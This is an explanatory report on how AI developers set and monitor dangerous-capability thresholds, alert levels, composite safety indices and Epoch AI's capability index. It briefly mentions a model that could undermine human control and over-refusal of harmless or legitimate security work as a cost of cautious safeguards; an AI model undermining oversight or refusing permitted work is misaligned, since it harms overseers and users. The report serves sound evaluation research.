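The wording in the table includes no test scores. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving out scores is common, although METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, identifies two developers, xAI and Magic, that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

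Verbal thresholds can adapt when a test saturates, but they also leave room for dispute over whether a model has crossed them. Until spring 2026, Anthropic's upper biology threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave significant help in the literal sense, but that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold to require that a model be able to substitute for one of a small number of leading specialists, but it also lowered the scale of harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

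Anthropic revised the threshold after models had arguably reached it, and preventing that kind of adjustment is one reason to set thresholds in advance. The revision may well have fixed bad wording. If the original threshold had included a test score, outsiders could more easily judge whether the company had corrected an error or moved the limit.

### Placing the alert threshold

The table lists critical thresholds, the levels of capability at which stronger safeguards must already be in place. A developer that discovers a crossing on the day it happens has no time left to put them in place, so it also needs an alert threshold to warn it earlier.

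Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to test models often enough to get warning before one reached a critical level. Its current framework adds alert thresholds, which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may lower these thresholds or test more often. The framework also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the critical levels but address smaller harms in their own right rather than serving as early warnings.

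Google DeepMind doesn't prescribe a size for the buffer between alert and critical levels, but simple arithmetic gives a reasonable first estimate. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold and the developer sees nothing wrong until the next round of tests. Capability keeps growing during that interval, and then for as long as the developer takes to build the safeguards. The alert threshold must be lower than the critical threshold by at least that much growth, plus a margin in case the test understates the model's true level:

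alert threshold = critical threshold − g × (T + R) − m

Here g is the growth rate, T is the interval between tests, R is the time the developer needs to respond, and m is the margin for measurement error.

Suppose that capability on some index grows by 14 points a year. The developer tests every 3 months and needs 6 months to respond, so it must allow for 9 months of growth, or 10.5 points. If the standard error of a score is 1.5 points, a one-sided 95% margin adds 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points. The alert threshold should then be about 13 points below the critical level. For a critical level of 160, it would be 147.

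| Change to the example | Distance below the critical threshold (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0 |
| Growth doubles to 28 points a year | 23.5 |
| Tests every month | 10.6 |
| Response takes 3 months | 9.5 |
| Standard error halves | 11.7 |

The growth rate matters most, and the developer doesn't control it. If growth doubled and the developer left its alarm at 13 points, a model that had narrowly missed triggering it could gain 7 points before the next test. The remaining 6 points would last about two and a half months, but the developer needs six months to respond. Responding faster would help more than measuring more precisely, which would make little difference. A developer that had built and tested its safeguards in advance would need much less warning.

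The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models often improve in jumps. Anthropic's models had earlier gained about 16 points a year on the company's own version of a capability index. Mythos Preview then scored 9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months before. That is most of the 10.5 points the example allows for nine months.

When a measure grows exponentially, the buffer between the alarm and the critical value has to be a ratio. A quantity that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in 9 months, so an alarm with 9 months of lead time must go off at about one fifth of the critical value. If the critical value were tasks that take a person 40 hours, the alarm would have to go off at tasks that take about 8 hours. A developer that wrongly assumed a doubling time of 7 months would set the alarm at 41% of the critical value and get just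 over 5 months of warning, even if it tested at exactly the right moment.

Some critical thresholds leave no room for an earlier alarm on the same measure. If the threshold for the simulated network attack is the first full completion, the completion rate stays at zero until a model crosses it, so a developer would have to watch the average number of steps completed instead. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview finished the attack less than five months later. To give nine months of warning, an alarm would have had to be set well below 11 steps, where many people would have dismissed it as premature.

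The margin for error covers only random variation, but tests can also consistently understate a model's ability. Results depend on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to bring out a model's best performance. On the network attack, models got up to 59% further when testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes), and their progress showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money than the testers could get more from the same model, and repeating the test at the lower limit wouldn't reveal this.

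### False alarms and misses

Lowering an alert threshold gives more warning but also causes more false alarms. The problem grows with the number of indicators. Suppose a developer tracks 20 independent measures, all at safe levels, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any round of tests. The chance of no false alarms in a round is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. With four rounds a year, that chance rises to 98%.

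False alarms matter because people learn to discount alarms. If one of the 20 measures has crossed its threshold and its test has an 80% chance of detecting the crossing, the developer can expect 0.8 true alarms and 0.95 false ones per round. A manager would be right to think each alarm is more likely false than true, but could ignore a real one as a result.

The developer could demand stronger evidence before each alarm. To bring the chance of any false alarm back to 5%, it would have to reduce the false alarm rate for each measure from 5% to about 0.26%. An alarm would then require a score 2.8 standard errors above a safe level, instead of 1.645. But the developer would also miss more real problems. A model whose true score was 2.5 standard errors above the safe level would set off the alarm only 38% of the time, down from 80%.

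Repeating a test after an alarm is a better compromise. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the false-alarm rate for each measure falls to 0.25%, while the chance of detecting the real crossing falls only to 64%. However, the developer has to include the time for the second test in its response time. A repeat also can't correct for a flaw that affects both tests, such as questions the model has already seen.

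Real measures are seldom independent, because they often involve the same model, the same testers and similar tasks. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is lower than 64%. One mistake in how the testers ran the model could also keep several alarms from going off.

A false alarm does the least harm when it leads only to a closer look. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company assesses how near the model is to the critical level, and may adjust the alert threshold if the model is still far away. Raising the threshold is sensible when the alarm was false, but a developer that did so after every alarm would eventually have no lead time left.

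### "Shown to be over" and "cannot be ruled out"

Many results will be too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the developer has to decide in advance how to treat them. It can act only when the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can act unless the evidence rules this out.

The laboratory trial in the last section found no detectable benefit from AI models but couldn't exclude a doubling of novices' success rate. If the threshold were a doubling, that result would be a reason to act under a "cannot be ruled out" standard, but the models would pass under a "shown to be over" standard.

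Anterola and colleagues use the first standard for their cyber threshold. To prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the alarm, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to exceed zero. But with the method they specify, the lower end exceeds zero as soon as a model has completed the attack once, so this safeguard has no effect. This is a small problem for a threshold of zero, since one genuine completion proves that a model can complete the attack.

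The problem is larger when the threshold is above zero, such as the 3.3% success rate that corresponded to $1 billion of harm. With ten attempts, a model would have to succeed at least twice before a developer could be 95% confident that its true rate was above 3.3%. If the true rate were 10%, three times the threshold, the developer would still miss the breach in about 74% of tests.

That is the main objection to waiting for proof, and incentives make it worse, because a company that runs fewer or weaker tests is less likely to find that its model is over the threshold. For biological weapons, conclusive proof might also require an actual attack or an experiment that nobody should run. But requiring proof makes a positive result hard to dispute, which matters for a threshold meant to bind competing companies, since each would have a reason to contest it.

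Developers have often used the more cautious standard. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology although it said it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic made a similar provisional decision for Claude Opus 4. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Google DeepMind builds the standard into its definition of the tracked level for stealth, which a model reaches when, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control.

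This standard makes the developer responsible for showing that a model is below the threshold, which gives it a reason to test well. But it can be very demanding. To rule out a success rate of 3.3% with 95% confidence, a developer would need 89 attempts at the network attack with no successes. A model with a true rate of 1%, safely below the limit, would have only a 41% chance of failing all 89. With such a model, the developer would more often than not strengthen its safeguards unnecessarily, which could mean refusing legitimate work by security researchers.

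The standard could also stop distinguishing worse models from better ones. If no affordable test can show that any new model is below the threshold, every release counts as over it by default. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" also needs a stated level of confidence, since nobody can rule out anything entirely.

Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and misses as a value judgement that whoever sets a threshold has to make. A developer can make that judgement explicit by estimating the loss from an unnecessary safeguard, c, and the loss from a missed crossing, L. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing is greater than c / (c + L). A developer that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act at a probability of 5%, which is roughly the "cannot be ruled out" standard. Waiting until the probability is 95% makes sense only if a false alarm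 is 19 times as bad as a miss.

For biological weapons, it is hard to see how a false alarm could be that much worse than a miss. The comparison might be closer for a minor cyber capability that defenders need as much as attackers do. A miss also does more harm with an open-weight model, because the developer can't add safeguards later, so the developer should act on a smaller probability.

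## Combining unlike measures into one index

A developer that tracks 20 measures against 20 thresholds still has to tell its managers whether things are getting better or worse overall. Engineers often use a combined score, or roll-up, which is a single number calculated from several measures. To build one, they put the measures on a common scale, make sure that higher is either always better or always worse, give each measure a weight, and choose a rule for combining them. Any of these choices can change the result, and the score can improve even while the measure of the most serious danger gets worse.

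### What a combined score is good for

The average project in Roedler and Jones's survey tracked 54 technical performance measures, and few managers can follow that many. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for people who compare countries, notes that a single index is easier to interpret than many separate indicators and makes progress over time easier to assess. It also warns that an index may disguise serious failings in some of its parts.

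Averaging many results also has a statistical benefit, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, each with a standard error of 5 points, and a new version of its model scores 3 points below the established level on every test. No single result would stand out. But if the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 5/√20, or about 1.1 points, so it has fallen by about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, also benefits from pooling results.

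Averaging helps less when the tests' errors are correlated, as they often are when one team runs all the tests. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the average would be 2.9 points, and the same fall would be very weak evidence of a real change.

An average reveals a small decline in all the measures but can hide a large decline in one. This is a drawback for safety, since one large failure can be enough to cause a disaster.

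### The Technical Risk Index

Garvey and Cho later called their index the Technical Risk Index. If a measure has to rise to its threshold, they divide the measured value by the threshold. If it has to fall, they divide the threshold by the measured value. They cap each result at 1, take a weighted average and subtract it from 1:

v = min(V / T, 1) where higher is better

v = min(T / V, 1) where lower is better

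index = 1 − Σ(w × v) / Σw

Here V is the measured value, T is the threshold and w is the weight. An index of 0 means the system meets every threshold, and an index near 1 means almost every measure is far from meeting its threshold.

The example is an imaginary weapon system with nine measures. The table gives each measure's value and score v at the first and fifth of six measurement dates.

| Measure | Threshold | Date 1 | Score | Date 5 | Score |
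|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing delay (milliseconds) | At most 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 1.03 | 0.971 |
| Mean time to repair (minutes) | At most 10 | 50 | 0.200 | 12 | 0.833 |
| Payload weight (pounds) | At most 950 | 2,112 | 0.450 | 1,008 | 0.942 |
| Time to coordinate an engagement (seconds) | At most 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.01 | 1.000 |
| Interceptors available | At least 150 | 67 | 0.447 | 142 | 0.947 |
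| Mean time between failures (hours) | At least 500 | 100 | 0.200 | 379 | 0.758 |
| Chance that a single shot succeeds | At least 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.916 | 0.94 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of damage assessment | At least 0.995 | 0.6 | 0.603 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Software modules coded | At least 763 | 578 | 0.758 | 723 | 0.948 |

Inverting the measures that have to fall keeps one slow process from dominating the index. For example, the engagement time at the first date is ten times what it should be. Without the inversion, this would count as an excess of 9, while a measure that has to rise can never be short by more than 1.

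Over the six dates the index falls from 0.63 to 0.478, 0.382, 0.243, 0.121 and 0, and Garvey and Cho call the trend good. At the fifth date the index is about four fifths lower than at the start, yet seven of the nine measures still miss their thresholds. Some of the misses are tiny, such as a processing delay 3% over the limit, but the system still runs for only about three quarters of the required time between failures. Garvey and Cho define performance risk as unacceptable if even one measure misses its threshold. The 0.121 is therefore a fair summary of how far the system has to go, but it can't be used to judge whether the system is acceptable.

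Mean time between failures has five times the weight of any other measure. The 2003 table gives its weight at the first date as 1, but this must be a misprint. With equal weights, the five measures that have to rise give an index of 0.415, but with a weight of 5 for mean time between failures they give the published figure of 0.586. The four that have to fall give 0.729 either way. *An Index to Measure and Monitor a System-of-Systems' Performance Risk* (Garvey and Cho, 2004) reprints the example with the weight as 5.

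With equal weights at the first date, the overall index would be 0.555 instead of 0.63, and the improvement by the second date would look half as large. A developer that changes its weights between reports has to recalculate the old values with the new weights, or readers can't tell whether the index moved because the system changed or because the weights did.

### Compensation and dilution

A combined score allows compensation when a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another. Garvey and Cho's cap at 1 prevents one form of this, because a system gets no credit for exceeding a threshold. But progress towards one threshold can still offset a lack of progress towards another. For example, the index improves by 0.096 between the second and third dates even though the mean time to repair stays at 43 minutes, against a limit of 10.

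The cap also keeps the index from giving early warning. Suppose a developer requires that a skilled attacker need at least 40 hours to get past its filters. If new attack methods cut the actual time from 120 hours to 41, the index stays at 0 even though the margin has shrunk from 80 hours to 1. Garvey and Cho (2004) suggest that teams could measure the distance to a more demanding objective instead of the threshold. An AI developer could likewise measure the distance to its alert thresholds, so that the index begins to rise before any measure becomes critical.

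Adding measures weakens the effect of each one. If 19 of 20 equally weighted measures meet their thresholds and the other reaches half of its threshold, the index is 0.5/20, or 0.025. With 54 equally weighted measures, even a complete failure of one would raise the index by less than 0.02. In the 20-measure example, the measure at half its threshold would need as much weight as the other 19 together to bring the index to 0.25.

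Garvey and Cho also propose colours, with green for exactly 0, yellow up to one third, orange up to two thirds and red above that. A system that misses any threshold therefore cannot be green. But 0.025 and 0.3 are both yellow, and a manager who has seen yellow at every review will probably not ask which measure caused it.

*A Performance-Based Technology Assessment Methodology to Support DoD Acquisition* (Mahafza, Componation and Tippett, 2004) objects that the index measures how much performance is missing but not how hard it will be to supply. The paper rates the difficulty D of closing each gap from 0 (certain success) to 1 (certain failure) and calculates the risk for each measure as 1 − v / (1 + (1 − v) × D). For the mean time between failures at the fifth date, a difficulty of 0.9 raises the risk from 0.24 to 0.38.

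The objection is right, but their formula does little to address it. The difficulty rating always adds less than 0.18 to a measure's risk. If a measure has reached 95% of its threshold and cannot go any further, its risk is still under 0.1. They also chose the ratings arbitrarily for their demonstration, and got much the same curve as Garvey and Cho, falling from 0.64 at the first date to 0.10 at the fifth.

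### Scale, direction and weight

Dividing by a threshold is one way to normalise measures, which means putting those with different units on a common scale. The OECD handbook describes nine methods, including ranking, measuring distance from the average in standard deviations, and min-max scaling, which sets the worst value to 0 and the best to 1.

Suppose three models withstand a skilled attacker for 5, 10 and 100 hours. Ranking spaces them equally. Min-max scaling gives them 0, 0.05 and 1, so the first two look almost the same although the second lasts twice as long. Dividing by a threshold of 20 hours and capping the result at 1 gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Min-max scaling is a poor choice for an alarm because a model's score can change when the model itself has not. If a fourth model lasts 1,000 hours, the third model's score falls from 1 to about 0.1.

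MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, decided against grading models by rank in its first safety benchmark, partly because rank does not measure actual risk (*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, 2024). The best grade had an absolute limit of 0.1% unsafe responses. The other grades depended on how a model compared with a reference model, which gave unsafe responses to 3.0% of prompts about sex-related crimes and 0.3% of those about weapons of mass harm. A model could therefore get the same middling grade in both categories while giving unsafe responses ten times as often on sex-related crimes. A stricter standard for weapons may well be sensible, but this one resulted from the reference model's performance, not from a judgement about harm.

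The way a team words a measure can matter as much as the scale. Suppose a filter has to block 99.9% of harmful requests and blocks 99%. Dividing the actual rate by the required rate gives a score of 0.991, which looks nearly perfect. If the team instead counts the requests that get through, the limit is 0.1% and the result is 1%, so dividing the limit by the result gives a score of 0.1. Garvey and Cho advise against using percentages close to 100 for this reason, though their own example includes one. An 87% chance that a shot succeeds, against a required 95%, scores 0.916, but the equivalent 13% chance of a miss, against an allowed 5%, would score 0.385. Because the score depends so much on wording, it is hard to accept their claim that an index of 0.5 is twice as bad as one of 0.25.

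Even on a common scale, equal increases may not be equal improvements. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a rise of 0.05 on a legal test need not represent the same improvement as a rise of 0.05 on a quantitative one. Even if it did, a good quantitative score would not make up for a legal citation that nobody can trace.

It is harder to decide which direction on a measure counts as better when two desirable things conflict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing would both average 50% across the two kinds of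 test, so a developer has to decide what the index is for before deciding whether to include over-refusal.

The same results show why weights are hard to choose. Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test refusal of harmful requests, so an equally weighted average would give refusal five eighths of the total. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, have a correlation of 0.89, so including both nearly counts the same thing twice. But grouping benchmarks by label is unreliable, because scores on another of the five, Do-Not-Answer, correlate with those on the truthfulness test instead.

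Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single underlying "safety ability" accounts for only 47% of the variation in the models' scores and fits the data poorly. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, account for 77%. This is a good reason to report three scores instead of one, but a weaker reason to drop tests that agree, since tests that agree across today's models can disagree when someone attacks a new one.

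The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones. It adds that a weight in an average is a rate of exchange between measures. In Garvey and Cho's example, a gain of 0.05 in the score for mean time between failures offsets a loss of 0.25 in any other score. Safety experts who say that biology is three times as important as cyber risk probably don't mean that a small improvement in biology would excuse a cyber decline three times as large, but using their answer as weights in an average would have that effect.

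### Two models and four rules

The combining rule determines how much a high score on one measure can compensate for a low score on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) arranges the usual rules in one family. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, allows the most compensation. The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root of the product, allows less, and using the worst value as the score allows none. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four measures. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

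The next table applies Garvey and Cho's scoring to two invented AI models.

| Measure | Required | Model A | Score | Model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests answered | At most 1% | 0.8% | 1.00 | 1.25% | 0.80 |
| Harmful cyber requests answered | At most 2% | 1.5% | 1.00 | 2.5% | 0.80 |
| Time a skilled attacker needs to get past the filters | At least 40 hours | 4 hours | 0.10 | 32 hours | 0.80 |
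| Time to block a misused account | At most 12 hours | 10 hours | 1.00 | 16 hours | 0.75 |
| Serious safety findings still open | At most 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.83 |

With equal weights, the ranking depends on the rule:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.80 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.80 | B |
| Worst value | 0.10 | 0.75 | B |
| Number of thresholds missed | 1 | 5 | A |

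B is very probably the safer model against deliberate misuse. An attacker who gets past A's filters in an afternoon can then ask for anything, so A's low rates of harmful answers apply only to users who don't try very hard. A does better on the count of missed thresholds because a tenfold miss and a near miss each count as one. But the count shows that neither model meets the developer's requirements, which neither average makes clear.

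Giving the critical measure more weight can't fully prevent a system that fails it from outscoring one that does better on it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, gives a short proof. If the critical measure has 90% of the weight, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else gets 0.10 overall, which beats a system that scores 0.09 on every measure. The same can happen at any weight below 100%. The paper concludes that a developer should first check which systems meet the safety constraints, then use a score to rank only those.

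A geometric mean reduces compensation but doesn't remove it. If B had scored 0.6 on every measure, A would still have beaten it with 0.63. A single zero also makes the whole product zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with one billionth. With its three measures, an organisation that scored zero on one and was perfect on the others would get 0.001. With 20 measures it would get 0.35, or 0.79 if zeros were replaced with 0.01 instead. Anyone who adopts a geometric mean to penalise failure should check how much the penalty depends on this arbitrary constant.

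Using the worst value as the combined score seems the natural choice for safety, and the first MLCommons benchmark did this. Each model's overall grade was its lowest grade on seven hazards, a rule the builders chose to avoid overstating safety. Five of the 13 models tested were "high risk" overall. Three of them had that grade on all seven hazards, and the other two did better on at least one. The builders warned that the grades from this trial version were not yet meaningful signals of safety.

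Using the lowest measure as the overall score has two drawbacks. The score doesn't change unless the weakest measure does, so a team that improves all the others sees no gain. The score is also sensitive to noise. If seven measures have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest result will on average be about 1.35 standard errors too low. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) advises special care when the lowest values are nearly tied, because a small error can then change which measure determines the result.

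The full version of the MLCommons benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), pools the responses on all hazards for its overall grade. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% of responses to be violations. If there were ten hazards with equal numbers of prompts, a model could fail on 0.9% of the prompts for one hazard and still get the top overall grade, provided it had no failures on the other nine. AILuminate also reports a grade for each hazard, so readers can check them individually.

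### When the risk has steps or routes

Asking how the parts of the system produce the harm is often a better way to choose a rule than deciding how strict to be. Garvey and Cho took this approach in 2004 for systems with several subsystems. The table shows their rules applied to two subsystems with risk levels of 0.2 and 0.5.

| Relation between the subsystems | Rule | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
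| Each adds its share to the total | Average | 0.35 |
| They are alternatives, and the team will pick the better one | Lower value | 0.20 |
| The weaker one limits the whole | Higher value | 0.50 |
| Each can back up the other | a × b | 0.10 |
| Each depends on the other | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.60 |

The same two inputs give a combined risk of anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60, depending on the rule. The last two rules are borrowed from probability and need caution when applied to indices. An index of 0.2 means that measures fall short of their thresholds by 20% on average, not that there is a 20% chance of failure, so multiplying two such indices gives a number without a clear meaning. For AI risk, it is better to use these rules on actual probabilities, where developers have them.

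Averaging is wrong when every step of an attack must succeed. The imaginary biological attacker in the section on choosing indicators had chances of 80%, 5% and 20% at the three steps. A model that raised the planning step from 80% to 100% would raise the average by 7 percentage points and the attack's overall chance of success by a quarter. A model that raised the laboratory step from 5% to 40% would raise the average by 12 points, less than twice as much, but would make the attack eight times as likely to succeed.

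Averaging is also wrong when any one of several routes is enough. Suppose that an attacker can try four ways past a developer's safeguards, three with a 1% chance of success and one with a 60% chance. The average is about 16%, but an attacker who tries all four has a 61% chance of getting through, if the attempts are independent. If the developer then finds six more routes and secures each to 1%, the average falls to 7%, while the chance that an attacker who tries all ten gets through rises to 63%. The developer's score improves because its list now includes more well-defended routes, even though the 60% route is no more secure than before.

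It is sometimes right to let a strong measure compensate for a weak one. If an attacker has to get past both a filter that stops half of all attempts and a monitoring team that stops 99%, and the two fail independently, only 0.5% of attempts get through. Scoring the system by its weaker layer would then be far too pessimistic. But layers may not fail independently. Two layers that each stop 90% of attempts may let through anywhere from 1%, if their failures are independent, to 10%, if the same attempts beat both. The developer can only find out the actual rate by testing the layers together.

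The things an index measures can also make each other worse. The OECD handbook cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together did substantially more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. A model that can both find software flaws and work for days without supervision might be a similar case, and an average of separate tests could not reveal the combined effect.

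### Testing the index

Since so many choices affect the result, the OECD handbook advises builders to test an index by leaving out each indicator in turn, trying other scales, weights and combining rules, and allowing for errors in the data. Varying everything at once, in thousands of random combinations, works best because some choices change the result only when others change too.

The handbook runs this test on a United Nations index of technological achievement in 23 countries. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts set by comparing the indicators in pairs. In the full test, the rule for combining the indicators affected the rankings most, followed by which indicators were included and which expert set the weights. The countries in the middle of the table moved most. The handbook concludes that if the range of choices reflected real disagreement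 among experts, the index would not be a robust measure of technological achievement.

One setting can change which model ranks higher in a published AI safety score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which supports the European Union's code of practice for AI, combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. The reader sets w, the weight on capability, on the dashboard. Counting capability against a model is reasonable because a model with bad tendencies does less harm if it isn't capable of much. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 50, and another has 80 and 30. The first ranks higher when w is below about 0.26 and the second when w is above that, and the test results can't determine which side of 0.26 is correct.

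The dashboard also offers a worst-case option, which takes each test item's lowest score across several conditions and then averages those scores over all items. A disastrous score on one item can therefore still have little effect on the result if many other items score well.

The ranking of the two invented models does badly in such a test. Model A leads on the arithmetic mean only if the attacker's time gets no more than about 22% of the weight, and equal weights already give it 20%. Leaving out any one of the four measures that A passes puts B ahead. So does rewording the biology and cyber measures as the percentage of harmful requests refused, which raises B's mean from 0.80 to 0.88 and leaves A's at 0.82. No developer should base a decision on a ranking that fragile. The individual results hold under all of these variations. A skilled attacker still gets past A's filters in 4 hours,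 and B still misses all five thresholds.

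## Estimating one capability score from many benchmarks

The ranking of the two invented models in the last section changed with the weights, and nobody could show that one set of weights was right. Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers, because 60% on a hard paper may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. They can solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the papers' difficulty and the students' ability together, from the marks alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same idea for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks.

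### How the statistical model works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as the model improves.

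Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has unusual machine-learning tasks and a slope of 0.08, a model with a capability score of 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has abstract puzzles and a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. In a plain average, the same progress would count more than twice as much on ARC-AGI. The statistical model treats both increases as a 10-point gain in capability.

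A benchmark has a steep slope when its questions are all about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that such a benchmark separates similar models well, but only when their ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty works over a wider range of ability, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as a chain of overlaps connects them. Suppose three benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the first and 20% on the second, so the second is 13.9 points harder. Model B hasn't taken the first, but scores 50% on the second and 20% on the third. Model C has taken only the third, and scores 50%. B is therefore 13.9 points more capable than A, and C is 27.7 points more capable than A, although A and C have no benchmark in common.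 The formula implies that C would score 94% on the first benchmark. Each link adds error, though, so a long chain through a few models is weak evidence.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so the computer has to estimate them together with the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. The computer then adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The researchers left out any model with three or fewer benchmark results because it would have overlapped too little with the others.

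Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI publishes the average as each AI model's score, along with a 90% interval.

The benchmark results alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zero has no special meaning, and the scale has no maximum.

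This method removes the need to choose a weight for each benchmark, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any questions. The refusal tests in the last section had the same double-counting problem, and fitting a curve to whole-benchmark scores doesn't solve it.

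### When the benchmarks are too easy

The S-curve also shows why saturation makes a capability estimate uncertain. The table uses an invented slope of 0.1 and a gain of 14 points, about a year's progress for the best models. The last column gives the standard error the capability estimate would have if this benchmark were the only evidence.

| Benchmark's difficulty | Expected score now | Expected score 14 points later | Gain (percentage points) | Standard error of capability now (points) |
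|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points above the model | 4.7% | 16.8% | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| Equal to the model | 50.0% | 80.2% | 30.2 | 2.0 |
| 30 points below the model | 95.3% | 98.8% | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 44 points below the model | 98.8% | 99.7% | 0.9 | 9.1 |

The standard errors follow from Epoch AI's assumption that scores become less noisy near 0% and 100%. If the noise is s at a score of 50%, it is 2s × √(p(1 − p)) at a score of p. The curve's steepness, α × p(1 − p), falls faster than the noise near 0% and 100%. Dividing the noise by the steepness gives the error in capability, 2s / (α × √(p(1 − p))), which therefore grows towards both ends. The table uses 5 percentage points for s.

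On a benchmark whose difficulty is 30 points below the model's capability, a year's progress raises the score by only 3.5 percentage points. By the end of that year, the standard error of the capability estimate has grown to 9.1 points, or nearly eight months of progress. Even if their errors were independent, it would take 21 benchmarks this easy to match one at the model's own level.

Mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%. The formula converts that into a lead of 35 points over the benchmark, however large the true lead is.

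Very hard new benchmarks don't immediately fix this. When almost every model fails a benchmark, the results give little information about its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, scores rise from 10% to 90% as capability rises by 44 points, which takes about three years at 14 points a year. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so the same rise takes about a year and a half. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. If they arrived too slowly, the most capable models, which a safety team most needs to measure, would be the first without reliable scores.

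### The published trend and its margin of error

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in that data, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, so it isn't clear which is more capable. Fable 5's interval is as wide as five and a half months of progress.

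The intervals show how precisely the data determine a model's score relative to the two anchor models, and they tend to widen further from the anchors. GPT-5 is an anchor and has no interval, because Epoch AI fixed its score by definition. GPT-5.1's interval is only 2.3 points wide, partly because its score of 149.6 is so close to GPT-5's. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

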